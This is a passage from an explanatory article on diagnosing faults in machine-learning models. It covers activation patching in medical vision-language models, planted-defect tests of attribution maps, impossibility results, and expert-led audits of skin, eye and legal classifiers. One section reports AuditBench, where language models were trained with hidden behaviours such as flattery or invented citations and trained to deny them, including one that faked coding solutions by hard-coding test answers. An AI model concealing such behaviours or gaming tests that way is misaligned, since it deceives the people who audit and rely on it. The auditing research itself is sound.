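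A model that flips less often is not necessarily better. On questions about whether a finding was present, MedGemma 27B flipped on 9.4% and the smaller MedGemma 4B on 18.2%. But when the researchers replaced the X-ray with a blank image, the 27B model gave the same answer 85% of the time and the 4B model 66%. Part of the larger model's consistency may therefore come from relying less on the X-ray. Setting feature 3818 to zero in MedGemma 4B did not have this drawback, because it made the model slightly more sensitive to the image.

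### Activation patching

Feature 3818 came from a search at one layer. Researchers can use activation patching to search a whole model for the place where an answer goes wrong. They run the model on two versions of a case, copy internal values from the first run into the second, and measure how far the output moves towards the first run's output.

*CRAFT* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used it to separate two failure modes of medical vision-language models. In *arbitration failure*, a model answers correctly from an image but changes its answer when the prompt includes a false statement. In *brake failure*, a model gives a diagnosis instead of answering "unknown" after the researchers hide the part of the image that matters.

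For arbitration failure, they measured how much the model prefers the wrong answer:

δ = log(probability of wrong answer) − log(probability of right answer).

A positive δ means that the model favours the wrong answer. They recorded δ for the ordinary prompt and for the prompt with the false statement. Next, they repeated the second run many times, each time replacing the output of one layer with the values saved from the ordinary run. The score for layer l is

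S(l) = |δ_false − δ_ordinary| − |δ_patched(l) − δ_ordinary|.

Suppose δ is −2 for the ordinary prompt and +1 with the false statement, and patching layer 15 brings it down to −1.5. Then S(15) = 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, so the patch removes most of the statement's effect. High scores in the last few layers are less informative because the model is already forming its answer there, so copying in the values from the ordinary prompt largely copies that prompt's answer.

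The researchers then looked inside the high-scoring layers at *attention heads*, small units that move information between parts of the input. They switched off one head at a time and selected the heads for which this reduced the effect of the false statement but barely changed accuracy on ordinary prompts.

For brake failure, they weakened one layer at a time and measured how much the probability of "unknown" rose when the important part of the image was hidden. They then selected heads the same way as before.

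In Hulu-Med 4B, a medical model, the heads behind arbitration failure were in layers 12 to 22 and those behind brake failure in layers 31 to 35. The table shows the effect of switching off the selected heads, or the same number of random heads.

| Hulu-Med 4B | No change | Random heads off | Selected heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a false statement placed before the question | 44.6% | 40.8% | 14.4% |
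| Follows a false statement placed just before the answer | 98.2% | 98.7% | 70.3% |
| Answers "unknown" when the key region is hidden | 37.9% | 45.5% | 65.2% |

Switching off parts of a model can change its answers for reasons unrelated to the failures, so the comparison with random heads is important. In the last row, switching off random heads accounts for more than a quarter of the improvement. Switching off the selected heads still helped clearly more in every row, which is strong evidence that they contribute to the failures. They don't explain all of the failures, since the model still followed most false statements placed just before the answer.

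Results for brake failure were weaker in another model, InternVL3.5. Switching off its selected heads raised the number of "unknown" answers on the same benchmark from seven of 31 cases (22.6%) to ten (32.3%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

Zhu and colleagues also trained two probes on Hulu-Med's internal values. One predicted whether the prompt contained a false statement, and the other whether the model would follow it. The first became accurate several layers before the second reached its peak accuracy. After the researchers switched off the arbitration heads, the first probe worked as well as before, but the second did much worse. This suggests that the heads affect whether the model follows the statement, not whether it detects the contradiction.

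Switching heads off could cause errors that these tests do not measure, because the added statements were always false and ignoring them was always right. In a hospital, the patient's notes are sometimes correct when the model's first reading of the X-ray is wrong, and a model that gives less weight to text might then miss the diagnosis. Radiologists cannot tell from X-rays whether a name like "arbitration head" is accurate, but they could test the altered model on cases in which the notes should change the diagnosis.

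## Experiments with deliberately planted defects

When an attribution map highlights a hospital's tag on an X-ray, the model may or may not have used the tag. Researchers can't check the map for a real hospital's model, because nobody knows everything that model relies on. Instead, they train a known fault, or *planted defect*, into a model of their own, confirm that the model relies on it, and score a diagnostic method on whether it reveals the fault.

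In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) found an attention head that focused on text in the corner of 123 out of 200 chest X-rays. When they erased the text, some of the head's attention moved to the lungs. But when they switched off the head in a model that diagnoses chest X-rays, only 5% of the diagnoses changed, and they changed no more often for the X-rays where the head had focused on text. The researchers conclude that other parts of the model carry the same information. A simpler explanation is that the diagnoses hardly depend on the text. The head already behaved this way in a network trained on everyday photographs, which could not have learned a link between hospital labels and disease.

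### Scrambled weights and bamboo forests

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a simple check for attribution maps. A researcher replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output backwards, and redraws the map after each step. Replacing the weights destroys what the network learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues repeated the check in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020). When they randomized the later layers, the maps from several methods hardly changed. One of these methods was guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that keeps only positive signals as it works back through the network.

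In the 2020 experiments, the researchers also planted a shortcut by putting every bird in their training photographs against the sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The resulting network could tell sky from bamboo 97% of the time with no animal in the picture, so it had learned the backgrounds. The attribution maps did highlight these backgrounds.

People used the maps less than this suggests. In the same work, 54 participants played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model. The median rating was 2 or 3 for a model that relied on backgrounds, depending on the type of map, and 3 or 4 for a sound model. Participants mostly judged the models by whether their answers were right, which doesn't help detect a shortcut that produces right answers.

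### Tags, stripes and blur

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations would reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, assess arthritis from knee X-rays, and name dog breeds. They planted three cues: a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes and a blurred background. For example, they pasted the tag "MGH" onto the hand X-rays of children before puberty.

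To confirm that a network relied on a cue, they took images without the cue that the network had not assigned to the target class, and added the cue:

spurious score = images that switch to the target class ÷ images tried.

If a network assigns 200 untagged X-rays to older age groups, and adding the tag switches 180 of them to "pre-puberty", its score is 0.9. The researchers counted a network as faulty if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three cues.

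They then scored the attribution maps with a measure of visual similarity, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

| Measure | What it compares | A good method scores |
|---|---|---|
| Known fault | The faulty network's map of a tagged image with an ideal map that highlights only the tag | High |
| Unknown fault | The faulty and normal networks' maps of an untagged image | Low |
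| False alarm | The faulty and normal networks' maps of a tagged image | Low |

The unknown-fault measure represents a tester who has never heard of the tag and happens to look at images without it. If the faulty network's maps look normal on those images, nothing will alert the tester. The false-alarm measure is high when a normal network's map looks like that of a network that relies on the tag, which could lead a tester to reject a sound model. These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays:

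| Method | Known fault | Unknown fault | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| SmoothGrad (average gradient over noisy copies) | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the network relied on it. Guided backpropagation did best on this measure and worst on the other two, which makes sense if its maps look similar whatever the network has learned. No method reliably revealed the blur, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

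The false-alarm scores were mostly higher than the unknown-fault scores. Adebayo and colleagues infer that the maps are more likely to make users suspect a sound model than to help them notice a hidden fault. But the unknown-fault scores are hard to interpret. Scores of 0.35 to 0.39 count as weak similarity on the researchers' scale, so the faulty network's maps did look different from the normal network's. However, a hospital with one model has no normal copy to compare it with, and two normal networks with different random starts might also produce different maps.

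Concept vectors revealed the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts, but missed the blur. When the researchers tested only ordinary clinical concepts, as someone unaware of the tag would, they found no significant difference between the faulty and normal networks. Concept vectors gave fewer false alarms than the maps. The researchers also ranked the training images by their influence on an output. For a faulty network, more of the top-ranked images contained the planted cue, but a tester would have to know the cue to pick a suitable test image and recognise the pattern.

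A tester who already suspects the tag hardly needs any of these methods. The tester can paste the tag onto some images and count how many answers change, which is how the researchers confirmed the fault. This works without access to the network's internal values. Explanations did worst at finding shortcuts nobody suspected, which is where they would be most useful.

### Two hundred people judge the models

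Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They told one group about possible spurious signals but not the other. The table gives median ratings, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| Explanation shown | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
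|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept vectors | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the group that had concept vectors and knew what to look for rejected the faulty model. The maps may have raised some doubt among people who had not been warned, since their median rating fell from 4 to 3 while the median without explanations stayed at 4. But a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale and wouldn't keep a faulty model out of use. The participants were judging dog breeds, so only trials with clinicians can show how a radiologist would do with X-rays.

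### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argued that the three measures were flawed because they use a different kind of similarity for each type of explanation, so a score for a map can't be compared with a score for a concept vector. Scores for maps alone can also be misleading. When Cardozo and colleagues replaced the maps with random noise, the known-fault measure was still 0.965, close to the 1.000 for a perfect map. Adebayo and colleagues had reported a similarity near zero for two images of random noise, so the score probably depends heavily on how the researcher scales the maps.

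Their alternative asks whether a second program can tell from an explanation that the model behind it is faulty:

1. Train 100 faulty and 100 normal networks, each from a different random start.
2. Produce explanations from 70 networks of each kind, and train a classifier to tell the two kinds apart.
3. Test the classifier on explanations from the other 60 networks.

The *Explainer Divergence Score* is the classifier's accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The researchers tested it on two datasets of simple computer-drawn shapes, with a small square, a stripe or faint noise as the planted cue. The ranges below cover the three cues.

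| Explanation | Flat shapes | 3D shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients maps | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training images | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

For the 3D shapes, the classifier was at least 98% accurate even on maps for images that had no planted cue and belonged to a class unrelated to the cue, although a person sees nothing unusual in those maps.

This is good evidence that explanations can contain traces of a fault that people overlook. It does not show that the traces can reveal an unsuspected fault in a single model, because the classifier was trained on 70 networks with the same planted cue it later had to detect. A hospital would already have to know the fault to build 70 faulty copies of its model. The result would be more useful if a classifier trained on squares and stripes could also detect a different kind of fault, such as reliance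 on chest drains.

Researchers have since tried to make the information in explanations easier to use. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into blocks and tests statistically, over a whole dataset, whether different models rank the blocks differently. *Hide and Seek* (2026) tests 11 strengths of planted shortcut instead of just a faulty and a normal model. Its method scores the real concepts in the images, and these scores shrank as the model came to rely on the shortcut instead. On two collections of photographs, the correlations between the scores and the change in reliance were 0.85 and 0.82 in absolute value.

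### A limit on what attribution can reveal

Better methods might not solve every problem. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved a limit for methods that are both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output for a baseline, such as a blank image. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the attribution it would get on its own. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method that averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

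A model with a single input is enough to show the problem. Suppose the input is the brightness of a watermark, which is 0.5 on this X-ray and 0 in the baseline. Here are the outputs of three possible models:

| Watermark brightness | 0 (baseline) | 0.4 | 0.5 (this X-ray) | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Model C | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

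Completeness requires the watermark's attribution to be 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 in all three models. But making the watermark slightly brighter doesn't change the output of model A, raises that of B and lowers that of C. Someone who sees only the attribution can't tell which model they have.

The theorem extends this to any number of features. For any two ways a model might respond to small changes in a feature, a flexible enough class of models contains one of each with the same attribution. So for any rule that decides between them from the attribution alone,

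sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1,

where sensitivity is the chance of detecting a response that exists, specificity is the chance of correctly finding none, and both refer to the least favourable model. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, which is just as good.

This is a worst case, and the methods might work better on networks trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five sets of tabular data and three of small images, and integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images. However, the image experiments tested single pixels, whereas a radiologist looks at whole regions of a map.

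The theorem also concerns small changes, not the complete removal of a cue. In the example, the attribution of 0.5 correctly gives the effect of removing the watermark. But when many pixels interact, a method has to divide their joint effect among them, so the attributions are not guaranteed to give the effect of removing a cue.

The researchers' alternative is to change the feature and run the model again. Suppose a tester varies one feature by up to δ and wants to detect a change in output larger than ε, and the output can change at most L times as fast as the feature. Then n random tries detect the dependence with probability of at least

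1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five tries have a 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%, chance of detection. For a watermark of ten pixels that can all vary at once, the researchers calculate that about 20,000 tries would detect it over 90% of the time. A computer can run that many tries, but somebody still has to suggest which pixels to vary.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a different proof, checked in the proof language Lean. When features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to the model, stable between equally good models, and complete. For example, if a chest drain and a monitor lead nearly always appear together, one copy of a network may rely on the drain and another on the lead. A ranking that is faithful to each copy will change when the developer retrains the network.

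### Explanations that read well

A written explanation is easier to follow than a heatmap, but it can be wrong without looking wrong. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) had three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and a version of Gemini) explain the actions of a program that tracked German electricity demand and adjusted power generation. They planted a fault by making the demand reading 600 megawatts too high at ten consecutive time steps.

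The program's estimate of demand drifted by up to 490 megawatts. None of the 30 explanations from this period contained any doubt about the reading. In one, GPT-4o called the program's response to the false reading routine.

The researchers also picked 20 occasions for each model when the program had moved generation in the wrong direction although it had a better option. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified the wrong action 16 times, and Gemini did so 19 times. The models cited correct figures but misjudged the action.

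The missed false readings are weaker evidence than they look. The program's ordinary error was about 403 megawatts, so a drift of 490 might also have escaped a simple alarm, which Raval and colleagues did not test. They also asked the models why the program had chosen its action, which presumes a good reason, and told them to leave out the maths. Asking whether the action was justified might have produced more warnings. Still, how well an explanation was written did not show whether it was right, which is a good reason to plant a few errors before relying on such explanations.

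### Sparse autoencoders and auditing agents

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether sparse autoencoders find real features, using artificial internal values made from 3,200 known features, about 20 of which were active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, three of the four designs tested recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Yet all four reproduced about 71% of the variation in the values, which developers would normally take as a sign of success.

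The autoencoders recovered almost only the most common features. This is a serious weakness for diagnosing model failures, because a shortcut that affects one patient in 1,000 may correspond to a rare feature.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a real language model while forcing the feature directions to stay close to random starting values. An AI grader rated these features almost as easy to interpret as those from ordinary autoencoders (0.87 against 0.90). A sensible name is therefore weak evidence that a feature matches something the model uses. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in image models. Most of the existing measures the researchers checked could not reliably tell a trained autoencoder from an untrained one.

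Planted defects can also test whole investigations. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations. They then trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. An auditing agent, another language model with a set of tools, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

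With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. In this behavioural test, a helper model wrote many varied text openings, and the model under test continued them outside the usual chat format. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall. Steering the model towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered models reported faults they didn't have.

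Sometimes the agent had the evidence but failed to use it. One model had learned to fake solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the test cases. A sparse autoencoder picked out features related to programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

Tools that look inside the model may still help with particular faults. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes clinical models with planted biases about race, age or gender. All three internal tools tested there helped an auditing agent find the race bias, but steering made the agent worse at finding the age bias. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that current internal tools do not give auditing agents clear gains.

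### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

Most planted shortcuts are probably easier to find than natural ones. The tag was visible, stayed in one place and switched at least 85% of the answers. A real model may rely slightly on several cues at once, including some with no location, such as the sharpness of the image. A method that misses an obvious planted tag will probably miss subtler shortcuts too, but finding the tag is much weaker evidence that the method would work in a hospital. Some natural shortcuts are easier to find than planted ones because the cue means something to an expert. The radiologist who noticed the missing chest drains knew what a drain was for, but nobody has experience that would help them notice meaningless stripes.

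Faults planted in language models can be artificially easy to find as well. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 specially trained models with their originals. The differences in internal values revealed the subject of the extra training, even when the models processed unrelated text. Training on a broad mixture of data would leave much weaker traces. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours would help with natural ones.

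How researchers plant a fault can affect an audit's success as much as the choice of tool. In experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues, auditing agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, averaged over the tools. The models in both groups had the same 14 behaviours and differed only in how they were trained. A success rate from one set of planted faults is therefore a poor estimate of the rate for natural faults.

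The best argument for explanation methods comes from faults that arose naturally. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that audits with these methods have repeatedly exposed faults in very accurate models, such as COVID-19 detectors that relied on side markers. Such audits can count only the faults that somebody found, so planted defects are valuable for measuring how many a method misses.

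Researchers can make planted faults more realistic by using cues from real equipment. *SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 100 features of breast MRI scans and the patients, then assembled datasets in which the scanner's magnetic field strength or the orientation of the image predicts the diagnosis. Field strength, like sharpness, is a cue that isn't confined to one part of the image.

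## How developers and domain experts carry out a diagnosis

Experiments with planted defects measure how well a diagnostic method works when researchers apply it. In ordinary use, someone has to choose a method, notice something odd in the results and decide whether it matters. Interviews with developers show how they do this, and several audits show what doctors and lawyers can add.

### What developers do when a model fails

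For *Faulty or Ready?*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 practitioners, each with at least three years' experience in industry or public organisations. They gave everyone the same imaginary task of deciding whether a network was ready for use. An intern had trained it to tell blind people which room they were in. The practitioners saw the network's accuracy, a table of which rooms it confused, and some sample photographs.

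The researchers had built several faults into the scenario. The training photographs came from the web and showed bright, stylish rooms, whereas users would photograph ordinary homes. Some objects also appeared in only one kind of room. For example, every living room had a television and no other room did.

Most practitioners started with the confusion matrix and looked for the most common errors. Only two worried that the network might perform poorly on photographs unlike those in its training set. Three-quarters of the more experienced practitioners discussed searching for hidden faults only after the interviewer raised the subject. One said, "If something hits 99.9% accuracy, I don't look at the saliency maps anymore."

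The practitioners had plausible ideas about what might be wrong, for example that the network had learned to associate a sink with the wrong room, but only three described a direct test. One would cover everything that wasn't white in a kitchen photograph, to see whether the network was recognising kitchens by their colour. Most of the others would add photographs or change the training settings, then retrain the network and see if it improved. A better score after retraining is weak evidence for the diagnosis, because extra photographs can help for many reasons.

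Experienced practitioners usually checked the network's design and training settings first. One called looking at the images "the last step". This order makes sense for ordinary training problems, but it could delay finding a shortcut. Researchers found both the missing chest drains and Mount Sinai's reversed emergency X-rays by looking at images.

Attribution maps were almost the only explanation method that practitioners mentioned. Some used them to check whether a model relied on the wrong features, and others to judge from a map's general shape whether training had gone well. Many used them to show clients why a finished model worked, which is unlikely to reveal a fault.

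The practitioners interviewed were describing what they would do with an imaginary model, and they might be more thorough with a real one. The scenario also needed no special knowledge, since everyone knows what a kitchen looks like. Even so, practitioners said they would consult domain experts about which features a model should use and which mistakes were tolerable. Getting access to those experts was one of their main problems.

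More recent studies suggest that much of this work is still manual. In interviews for *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* (2025), some developers said they relied on print statements, logs and small tests. One had written scripts that record the details of every failure in a table, and another asked ChatGPT to write the diagnostic code. Faults can also appear after release. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues held seven focus groups on what developers record about models in use, because these models usually fail by making wrong decisions rather than by crashing.

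### When explanations disagree

Developers who try several explanation methods may get conflicting answers. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two of them almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists usually looked at the five to ten features with the highest scores, so they counted different lists of top features as a disagreement.

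The researchers turned this into a measure:

feature agreement = features that appear in both top-k lists ÷ k.

Suppose a model predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. One method's top three features are past crimes, age and race, and another's are age, past crimes and sex. The lists share two of three features, so their agreement is 2/3. A stricter measure counts only features in the same position on both lists, so here the agreement is zero.

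Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods. On a network that sorts news articles by topic, most pairs of methods scored below 0.1 on the stricter measure of agreement about the top 11 words. On photographs, two methods that score whole regions ranked them very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. Neither is necessarily wrong, because they measure different things.

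In a second study, 25 people from universities and companies compared pairs of explanations for a network that rated defendants' risk of reoffending. When the explanations disagreed, participants mainly chose one because its method had better theory behind it or was newer (33%), because the explanation matched their intuition (32%), or because its method was the usual choice for data in tables (23%).

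Relying on intuition is risky when looking for a shortcut, because shortcuts are often surprising. A developer who prefers the more plausible explanation may discard the one that reveals the fault.

Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of practitioners used arbitrary rules or did not know how to resolve disagreements between explanations, but this figure is based on only 14 people who had met the problem at work. Seven had personal rules of thumb, five had no clear method, and two suggested measuring how faithful each explanation was.

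In a survey published in *Position* (2026), 44.1% of practitioners did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 38.2% had no way to fit explanations into their work. Yet 44.1% said that explanations had helped them significantly. The paper warns that people who liked explanations may have been more willing to respond, and that practitioners in earlier research were sometimes enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

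### Dermatologists and generated images

Doctors rarely know how to inspect a network's internal values, but a dermatologist can easily say how two pictures of a mole differ. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, built an audit around this skill using *counterfactual images*, which are generated versions of an image changed just enough to alter a model's output.

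The audit covered five classifiers that can separate melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer, from harmless lookalikes. DeepDerm and ModelDerm came from academic research, and Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD) were phone apps. The researchers built the fifth, SIIM-ISIC, to imitate the winner of a 2020 competition. For each classifier, the audit went as follows:

1. The researchers trained a generator to alter skin images so that the classifier's output changed, while the images stayed realistic and close to the originals.
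2. For each original, the generator made one version that the classifier rated benign and one that it rated malignant.
3. The researchers discarded pairs that failed to produce opposite verdicts or contained visible glitches.
4. Two dermatologists, working separately, viewed the pairs in random order without knowing the classifier's verdicts. They said which image looked more like melanoma, then described the differences in their own words.
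5. The researchers counted how often each difference appeared and which verdict it went with.

Generators can also make changes that don't affect the classifier's verdict, and a dermatologist might mistake these for the classifier's reasons. The researchers therefore modified an existing generator to penalise such changes. They also compared the two generated images with each other instead of with the original, so that changes common to both would not count.

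The dermatologists examined thousands of images, some dermoscopic (taken with a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin) and some clinical (taken with an ordinary camera). The table shows some of the features they found.

| Feature | Effect on the classifiers | Medical assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Towards melanoma, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Sound |
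| Irregular network of pigment | Towards melanoma in DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD | Sound |
| Blue-white veil over the lesion | Towards melanoma, most clearly in SIIM-ISIC | Sound |
| Brown spots on surrounding skin | Direction varies by classifier | Doubtful, though they may reflect age or sun exposure |
| Hair on surrounding skin | Usually towards benign in dermoscopic images | Doubtful, though it may show where on the body the lesion is |
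| Grooves in surrounding skin | Towards benign in Scanoma and ModelDerm | Doubtful, for similar reasons |
| Pink tint across the image | Direction varies by classifier | Almost certainly unwanted |

An attribution map would probably have missed most of these, because many of them overlap or cover the whole image.

The researchers tested the effect of tint by shifting the colours of 20,260 dermoscopic images. Making the images pinker lowered DeepDerm's melanoma score by up to 0.17 and raised Scanoma's, as the dermatologists' descriptions had suggested. So a different lamp or camera setting could change how a model classifies a borderline lesion. The test is strong evidence that colour affects the scores, but the researchers could not test most of the other features this way because no reliable tool existed for adding or removing them without changing the rest of the image.

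More seriously, darker surrounding skin in clinical images pushed the classifiers towards predicting melanoma. This happened most often with SIIM-ISIC, whose training images showed only light skin. The generator may not have separated skin colour from lighting, so the audit can't show which one the classifiers responded to. A response to either could harm patients with dark skin, because many cameras are designed to reproduce light skin well.

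A comparison of five classifiers showed that the same feature can have opposite effects on their predictions. ModelDerm rated darker lesions as less likely to be cancer in dermoscopic images, a type absent from its training data. Developers may therefore learn little about one classifier from an audit of another, even if both do the same job.

Agreement with doctors did not guarantee accuracy. Scanoma agreed most closely with the dermatologists about which image in a pair looked more malignant, but other classifiers were more accurate on real images. All five classifiers did poorly on photographs from Stanford's clinics, the only collection known not to overlap with any of their training data. A hospital would still need external validation even if the basis for a classifier's predictions looked sound.

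The counts are also only a rough guide to how much each feature matters. A feature appears more often if the generator can change it easily and people can see the change. If a classifier responds strongly to something too subtle for a dermatologist to notice, this method will miss it.

### From a list of features to an audit

Doctors may recognise a feature without knowing why it predicts a disease. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang and colleagues (2024) showed generated images to a panel of experts from several disciplines. Their generator changed one feature at a time, so the panel could consider each change separately. The panel then proposed causes for the link between feature and disease, including social ones.

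The study covered retinal photographs, photographs of the outside of the eye, and chest X-rays. Some features were familiar signs of disease, such as an enlarged heart, but others were not part of the patient's body. Eye makeup was linked to predictions of low haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. One plausible reason is that women wear more makeup and have lower haemoglobin on average, so the network could use makeup as a clue to sex.

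Such explanations are hypotheses, and a panel's agreement does not confirm them. Here, a tester could compare the network's predictions for the same women with and without makeup. DeGrave and colleagues' dermatologists had the narrower task of describing what changed, and the researchers then counted the descriptions. A mixed panel is more useful when the cause might lie outside medicine.

Neither study tells a hospital what to do about a fault. *The medical algorithmic audit*, a 2022 framework by Xiaoxuan Liu, Ben Glocker and colleagues, sets out a fuller procedure:

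1. **Scoping.** Define what the model is for, who will use it and what the audit should cover.
2. **Mapping.** Describe how the model fits into patients' care, list the ways it might fail and consider the consequences of each.
3. **Collecting artefacts.** Gather the model, its documents, details of its training data and earlier test results.
4. **Testing.** Look for patterns in the errors, compare groups of patients and try inputs designed to make the model fail.
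5. **Reflection.** Weigh the risks and decide how to reduce them.
6. **Post-audit.** Report the results and plan further monitoring.

For the invented collapsed-lung model, the mapping step would involve asking where in the hospital doctors will use it. An emergency doctor would point out that patients in the emergency department rarely have chest drains yet. The developers would then know to test the model separately on patients without drains, before anyone had noticed a pattern in its errors. The framework makes developers and users jointly responsible for audits.

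Sharing the work can be difficult when experts have little time. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) describes a team that built a language-model system with experts in teaching. The experts helped write the criteria for judging the system, but they provided too few example conversations, so the team had to generate more data. The team also combined the experts' and developers' judgements with scores from a language model.

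### A lawyer and a list of misleading words

In legal work, a developer can show an expert some of the possible shortcuts as a list of words. Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, studied networks that read the facts of a case and predict whether the court found a violation. One of the researchers, Oana Ichim, is an expert on the court.

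In one collection, the word "represented" appeared in 68% of the training cases without a violation and 17% of those with one. The two groups were the same size, so a rule that predicted "no violation" when the word appeared and "violation" when it didn't would be right about three-quarters of the time. Adding the word to a case with a violation could reverse a trained network's prediction.

The word was there because of how the court writes its documents. Most of the "no violation" cases were complaints the court rejected on procedural grounds, without considering their merits. Their facts nearly always began with a standard sentence about the applicant and their lawyer. In other cases, this information was in a separate section that the dataset left out.

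Paragraph numbers were another clue, since the facts started at a later paragraph when another section came first. When the researchers deleted the numbers from the test cases, the original network's score fell from 81 to 51 out of 100. (The score, called F1, penalises both missed cases and false alarms.)

To find and suppress misleading words, the researchers:

1. Trained very small decision trees to predict the outcome from single words, listed the words the trees used, deleted them and repeated the process.
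2. Asked Ichim to mark the listed words that had no place in legal reasoning. For the task of predicting any violation, these included "represented", "national", "mr" and "lawyer".
3. Retrained the network together with a second one, which tried to detect the marked words from the first network's internal values.

The first network's training minimises

prediction error − λ × second network's error,

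where λ sets the balance between the two. As in the Boston chest X-ray experiments, this penalises the first network when the second succeeds. The researchers used the same technique to suppress the country involved and the length of the text.

They then compared the paragraphs that most influenced the network's output with those an expert marked as relevant in 50 cases per collection. They used integrated gradients to score each paragraph's influence. If the expert marked four paragraphs in a case, and two of them were among the four highest-scoring paragraphs, the agreement was 50%. The table shows the average agreement on the test cases.

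| Task | Random choice | Original network | Paragraph numbers removed | Words, country and length also suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict any violation | 28.2% | 29.7% | 31.5% | 34.5% |
| Predict which articles the applicant relied on | 36.7% | 39.1% | 41.5% | 44.8% |
| Predict which articles the court found violated | 36.7% | 40.1% | 41.9% | 46.0% |

Agreement with the expert improved on every task, and the score for predicting any violation stayed at about 81. But the original network's agreement was barely higher than that of randomly chosen paragraphs, and the final network's was only six to nine points above random. The researchers suspect that the networks had come to rely on other misleading cues. Integrated gradients may also poorly reflect what a network uses, so low agreement does not prove that the network relied on the wrong evidence.

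The method takes little of a lawyer's time, because the lawyer reads a short list of words instead of thousands of pages of cases. But the lawyer never sees a cue that the decision trees miss, or one that depends on a combination of words. Experts may also disagree about which words are misleading, as the researchers acknowledge. In one task, Ichim marked "religious" as misleading because the word alone does not indicate whether anyone's rights were violated. Another lawyer might keep it, since freedom of religion is one of the rights the court protects.

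### AI agents that diagnose and repair

AI agents can now carry out much of the developer's part. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *EvalRx*, present a system in which agents investigate a model's errors and try to repair them. It starts from a fixed set of cases with correct answers and has five stages:

1. **Probe.** The agents run the model and measure its behaviour on each case, for instance whether rewording a question changes the answer.
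2. **Explore.** They test which measurements are associated with errors and correct for the number of tests.
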